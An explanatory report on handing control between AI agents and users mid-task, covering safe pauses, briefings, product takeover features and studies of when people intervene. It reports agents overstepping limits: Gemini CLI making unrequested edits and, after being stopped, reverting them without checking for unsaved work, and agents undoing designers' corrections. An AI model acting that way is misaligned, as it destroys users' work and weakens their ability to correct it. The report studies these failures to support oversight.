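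Fast recovery is also risky. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse while trying to fix it. A sensible compromise is for the agent to take only reversible steps at first to limit the damage, such as disconnecting the infected computer or withdrawing access to the spreadsheet. The agent should ask the user before wiping the disk, which might be more thorough but would destroy any files without a backup.

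## Handing control back to the user mid-task

In a handover, the agent stops mid-task and passes control to the user. For example, an agent repairing an infected computer may stop to ask before wiping the disk, which leaves the user with a half-repaired computer and a decision to make. In a takeover, the user takes control from a running agent, and in a handback, the user returns control to the agent after acting. Product documents use these words loosely. OpenAI, for example, says that the user "takes over" the browser even when the agent has stopped and asked for help.

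A user who takes over from an agent needs different information from one who receives a handover. The first has usually been watching and has a reason for stepping in, while the second may have spent the last hour on something else. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) also distinguishes takeover from interruption, in which the user stops the agent without doing any of its work.

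### One cycle in a flight booking

Suppose the agent that is booking Maria Lopez's refundable flight to Lisbon has clicked "Pay", and the payment page now asks for a code that her bank has sent to her phone. A complete cycle has six stages:

1. Trigger: the agent can't continue without the code, so it starts a handover. Maria could also start the cycle with a takeover, for instance because she sees a wrong date.
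2. Safe pause: the agent stops where no action of its own is still under way.
3. Briefing: Maria learns what has happened and what she has to do.
4. User action: she enters the code, and perhaps changes something else.
5. Handback: she tells the agent to continue.
6. Check: before its next action, the agent reads the page again and works out what changed.

When an agent can safely pause depends on what it is doing. If a user presses the pause button while the agent is filling in an address, it can stop after that field. If the agent has just clicked "Pay", it should wait for the site's response before stopping, because otherwise neither the agent nor the user might know whether the payment went through.

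A pause must also deal with any action the model is still preparing. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that freezes the agent between steps and gives each version of the task a number. If the user pauses and changes the task, the number goes up, and the system discards any action that arrives with the old number. If Maria changed her return date while the model was preparing its click on "Pay", the click would never reach the airline. The system can't recall a click it has already sent.

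The screen can also change without any action by the user. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a program that watches the screen while the agent is thinking. In a color-matching game, the agent chose a cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. The program discarded the click, which would have landed on orange. A booking page needs the same protection if a fare or a button can change while the user is looking for a code.

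### What the briefing must contain

A screenshot of the payment page would show Maria where to type the code, but not what the agent had already done. A full briefing could look like this:

| Part | Line for the flight | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reason and request | "Your bank has sent you a code. Please enter it on this page." | Maria tries to fix something else |
| Finished steps | "I chose the Flex fare for May 12–19 and entered your name and card." | She repeats work |
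| Uncertain steps | "I clicked 'Pay' once, at 2:14. The airline has not confirmed the booking." | She pays twice |
| Details to check | "$368, for Maria Lopez, on the airline's own website." | She authorizes the wrong payment |
| Deadline | "The code expires at 2:24. After that, I will not retry the payment without asking you." | She rushes, or assumes the agent will retry |
| Next step | "After you hand back, I will look for a booking number. I will not click 'Pay' again." | She and the agent both pay |

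The line about uncertain steps matters most when a purchase is half-completed. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes in which people publicly reported losing control of coding agents. In one, part of the program displayed an error although another part had already completed the change. The error led to a retry, which created duplicate work. A similar retry during a flight booking could buy two tickets.

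A briefing can be wrong, so the user needs a way to check it. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studies coding agents that take over unfinished tasks from other agents. It instructs the new agent to treat the previous agent's notes as historical evidence and inspect the project before relying on them. Similarly, Maria could check her bank's app before paying again. As with confirmation prompts, the program should supply the amount and web address.

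Six lines are a lot to read on a phone, so the request and the uncertain payment should come first. The rest should be easy to find whenever Maria looks. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a single view of the task that users see both when the agent calls them and when they check in themselves.

### Takeover and supervision in current products

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, but the help page *ChatGPT agent* still describes how takeover worked. When a website required a login, the agent paused and the user took control of its browser. The agent captured no screenshots until the user returned control. It then tried to continue where it had stopped, but sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user to take over a second time.

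The product also had a Watch Mode for sensitive websites, such as email or banking sites. According to OpenAI's description at launch in July 2025, the agent paused when the user became inactive or left the conversation. This made it harder to leave the agent unsupervised, but a person can keep a window active without reading it. Watch Mode also removed much of the benefit of delegating the task.

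ChatGPT Work, the replacement for long tasks, does nearly the opposite. Its browser runs on a remote computer and, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, keeps working after the user closes the conversation. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, so safety now depends more on the agent recognizing when to stop and less on the user being present.

In July 2026, OpenAI still limited this browser to public websites that required no sign-in or payment. It added a secure sign-in form in August. If the agent gets stuck, it asks the user to take over. The user can also ask in the chat for a link that gives them control.

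MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports mixed results from a test the day after the sign-in feature launched. On a Mac, the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over when the interface was frozen or the login panel was missing. On an iPhone, the reviewer took over to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and the agent then collected the requested data. The problems on the Mac may have been temporary, but they show that a user may be unable to help even when the agent asks at the right moment.

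OpenAI has also replaced Atlas, its web browser that had a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9, 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app or a Chrome extension. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the user and the agent see the same page in the app's own browser, and the agent can wait while the user signs in. Users can also select part of a page and attach a comment, which lets them correct the agent without doing the step themselves.

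A preview feature of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, lets a computer-use agent email a reviewer, who may not be near the computer, when it needs confirmation or information. The email contains the question, the deadline, a link to the agent's activity and a box for the answer. If nobody answers, the agent stays paused until the deadline passes, and then the run stops.

Stopping is a sensible default before a payment. It is less helpful when the agent has updated half of a set of records, because someone still has to find out which ones. Microsoft warns customers not to rely on an agent's requests for the user to step in as a fail-safe, because they depend on the model's behavior and may not appear every time a person would want a pause. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT agent suggest that the warning applies more widely, since the agent asked for confirmation in only about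 91% of the cases where it should have.

### When people step in during web tasks

Agents could also learn when to stop from records of when people intervene. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such records in a dataset called CowCorpus for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people each did 20 web tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each person chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and users could let it continue, pause it or act themselves.

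On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On the tasks people had chosen, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These figures imply about 500 human steps, but the paper gives a total of 1,476, so the exact amount of human involvement is unclear.

People intervened for three main reasons:

- **To correct errors.** The agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for a product, or repeated an action that didn't work.
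- **To get what they preferred.** The agent ignored a price limit, or the user realized only while watching that they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste.
- **To help with difficult websites.** The agent struggled with menus and CAPTCHAs. Some people also stepped in before anything went wrong, especially if a mistake might be impossible to undo.

To compare users, Huq and colleagues measured how often each person intervened, how many steps they took, how late in the task they acted and how often they handed control back. A clustering program then sorted the 20 people into four groups:

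| Style | When users intervened | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | The agent usually finished alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively and earlier | They consistently handed back control |
| Hands-on | Often and relatively late | They alternated with the agent |
| Takeover | Rarely and late | They tended to finish the task themselves |

The researchers chose the number of groups, and four groups of 20 people are necessarily small. Participants were 20 to 30 years old and knew about agents. Most of their own tasks involved looking up information, so people might behave differently when an agent spends their money. They could also try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, which may have removed some of the worst runs.

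### The model that predicts intervention

Huq and colleagues trained models to decide at each step whether the user was about to intervene. They left out the hands-off group, who provided no interventions to learn from. Users had intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test.

| Model | Steps judged correctly | Interventions predicted | Requests that matched an intervention | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
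| Never asks | 85% | 0% | None made | 0 |
| Always asks | 15% | 100% | 15% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 22% | 18% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 43% | 21% | 0.26 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 32% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 24% | 92% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 85% | 22% | 50% | 0.30 |

The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Before training, Gemma asked at almost every step, and its gain came mainly from asking less often. After training, it judged no more steps correctly than a program that never asked. Its precision did improve, but it predicted only 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms.

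The timing score is meant to reward requests that come at the right step. For each actual intervention, it is

σ(*c* − 0.2 × Σ *d*²) / σ(1)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The value of *c* is 1 if the model asked at exactly the step where the user intervened, and 0 if it didn't. Each earlier false alarm adds the square of its distance *d* from that step. Suppose the user intervened at step 6:

| Steps at which the model asked | Timing score |
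|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.94 |
| 3 and 6 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.02 |

An unnecessary request lowers the score only slightly if it comes just before the intervention, but removes nearly all of it if it comes at the start. The printed formula would give a model that never asks a score of 0.68, but the paper reports 0, so the researchers presumably treated missed interventions differently. The ranking of the models stayed consistent when they varied the penalty of 0.2.

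The score still treats the user's timing as ideal. If the user stepped in at step 6 to correct a mistake from step 5, it would have been more useful for the agent to ask at step 5, but the score counts that request as a false alarm.

### Predicted interventions and necessary ones

Predicting when users will intervene doesn't show whether they should. People often miss plausible mistakes, as in the experiments with silent defects, and a model that perfectly imitated them would miss the same ones. It would also never ask a hands-off user anything, even before an irreversible payment. Users also sometimes intervene when nothing has gone wrong, because they are impatient or have changed their minds.

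A better test would have experts mark the steps where the agent needs information, authority or help, and would compare those with the steps where users intervened. A product could use predictions of the user's behavior to decide how often the agent checks in about preferences, and fixed rules to stop it before certain payments regardless of the user's style.

Huq and colleagues tested whether people liked PlowPilot, a new agent that used the predictions to ask for help only when the model predicted an intervention. Four of the original participants returned to try it, and 12 new people joined them. These 16 people rated PlowPilot 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. Huq and colleagues call this a rise in usefulness, but the average covers six questions, including how much control people felt they had and whether the agent matched their preferences.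 The average rating for whether people finished faster than they would have alone was 5.25 out of 7, up from 4.05.

This is weak evidence that the predictions caused the improvement. The researchers did not assign people randomly to the two agents, and the 12 newcomers had never used the old one. The returning and new participants gave similar ratings, but with only four people in one group, the comparison could easily miss a difference. PlowPilot also interrupted people less, which they may have liked even if it asked at the wrong moments. A comparison with an agent that asked equally often at random steps would separate the two explanations. The study measured people's impressions, not how many mistakes the requests prevented.

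### How long people need to regain awareness

Research on automated driving offers more direct evidence about what happens after a handover. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a diagram and judged their relative speeds. Their placement stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgment of speed was still improving at 20 seconds, so people can know where everything is before they understand what is happening.

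Drivers can also take the wheel long before they have full control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, *Transition to Manual* (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. In *Take Over!* by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers with five seconds' warning decided faster than those with seven, but responded less well. Even without urgency, the 26 drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

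These times don't transfer directly to software. A driver can see most of the relevant situation through the windshield, but Maria can't tell from the payment page which fares the agent rejected or whether it has already clicked "Pay". She may also have been away for an hour. She could easily need more than 40 seconds, even with a good briefing.

Two findings probably apply: a fast response doesn't prove that the person understands the situation, and time pressure can make the response worse. A software agent can often wait, so it should let the user read without a countdown. It should show a deadline only if one exists, such as when a bank code will expire or an airline is holding a seat for ten minutes.

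Waiting for the user can still lead to a worse result. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rules for transferring control that weigh the quality of a person's decision against delay and the effort of coordination. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of choosing a ticket that Maria can't use, asking her would reduce this to 2%, and a wrong ticket costs $368. Asking her would then save about $103 on average. If waiting three hours for her answer would raise the fare by an average of $15, the agent should wait. If the last seats will probably sell out in ten minutes, it should try to reach her by phone or follow a rule she set beforehand.

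### Stops that leave an unclear state

A user who stops an agent may still not know what it has left behind. Wang and colleagues separate failed interventions and handoffs from incidents in which nobody intervened in time, because the user could have done different things in each case. In Yan's 30 episodes, the user's intervention fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight, and failed in eight. In the rest, the user did not try to intervene or the outcome is unknown.

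A user typed "STOP" when Google's coding agent Gemini CLI began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to reverse the edits without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. To pause safely, an agent therefore also has to get the user's agreement before cleaning up.

Resuming can be just as uncertain. After an unexpected shutdown and two restarts, a user of OpenAI's Codex found the latest conversation replaced by an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button. They didn't press it because the agent might have repeated steps that had already taken effect. Yan recommends showing which steps will be repeated before offering the button. On the flight booking, Maria could safely press "Continue: look for a booking number", but she would know to check her bank before pressing "Continue: submit payment".

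Yan chose well-documented cases and coded all of them alone, so the counts don't show how common these failures are. But the reporters were mostly experienced developers with access to logs, so other users would probably find it even harder to work out what had happened.

### Users who lack the skill or context

Handing over a problem doesn't help if the user can't solve it. Maria can enter a bank code, but she may not know what to do if the payment page rejects a security certificate. The agent should then ask her a question she can answer, such as whether to abandon this airline, or suggest who could help.

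Microsoft's arrangement normally sends requests to the person who built the computer-use tool. That person probably understands why the agent is stuck on a screen, but may lack the context to know which of two similar invoices the accounting department wants to pay. They can follow a link to the agent's activity, but someone who knows the supplier should make the decision about the invoice. Reviewers also need an easy way to answer "I don't know", because they may guess if the box accepts only "Yes" or "No".

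### Private data during takeover

Users often take over to enter information that the agent should not see. ChatGPT agent stopped taking screenshots during takeover, and the newer cloud browser sends a username and password directly to the web page without showing them to the model. Microsoft advises reviewers not to put passwords or card numbers in their replies, because the company's systems may store the replies where other authorized employees can read them. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to enter passwords on the website, never in the chat.

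Hiding a password doesn't limit what the agent can do with the account. In the cloud browser, the user stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or they clear the browser's data. Someone who signs in so the agent can look up one bill may give it access to the whole account for weeks. The handback message should list the accounts that are still signed in and include an option to sign out after the task.

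Data can also leak just after takeover. If Maria returns control while her full card number is still visible, the agent's next screenshot may include it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of three coding tools, found that in all 15 runs, content the agent had fetched stayed in the session's record after the task. A browser could reduce the risk of a leak by masking sensitive fields before it shows the page to the agent again.

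If the agent doesn't watch while the user is in control, the user keeps their privacy, but the agent can't be sure afterwards what they did. It can compare the page before and after, but a user who takes over to pay for a booking might pay in her bank's app, leaving the page unchanged. The program can ask her to choose between "I entered the code", "I paid another way" and "I changed the booking", which gives the agent the information it needs without recording her screen.

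### Agents that undo the user's correction

The agent's check must also distinguish the user's changes from its own mistakes. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers worked with an agent on a shared canvas. After each round of actions, the agent compared the canvas with its plan, but it couldn't tell who had changed what. It sometimes misread or reversed the designers' edits, and the designers who experienced this avoided intervening again.

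Coding agents seem to avoid overwriting other people's edits fairly well, at least in simple cases. Only one of the three tools in *Ring-0 by Default* checks whether someone else has changed a file before the agent updates it, but the other person's edit survived in all 99 valid runs because the agents reread the file or appended to it. In the two tools without a check, the safety of the user's work depends on the model continuing to do this.

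Son and colleagues built a second agent, Cleo, that records its own changes separately from the user's. It gives priority to the user's edits and revises its plan only if those edits conflict with the plan or point in a new direction. Twelve designers gave Cleo 255 requests. They worked on the canvas at the same time as Cleo during about a third of the requests and stopped it during only 7%, so users don't always need a full handover to make a correction. The study did not compare the two agents directly, so it can't show how many overwritten edits the new design prevented.

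The designers' edits also had different purposes. Some demonstrated a change they wanted the agent to repeat, some completed a step it had not reached, and others developed a separate copy. If Maria changes her return date, the agent should keep the new date and check the fare again. If she pays for the ticket herself, it should skip the payment, and if she opens another tab to look at hotels, it should leave that tab alone. If it can't tell whether she has paid, it should ask before clicking anything.
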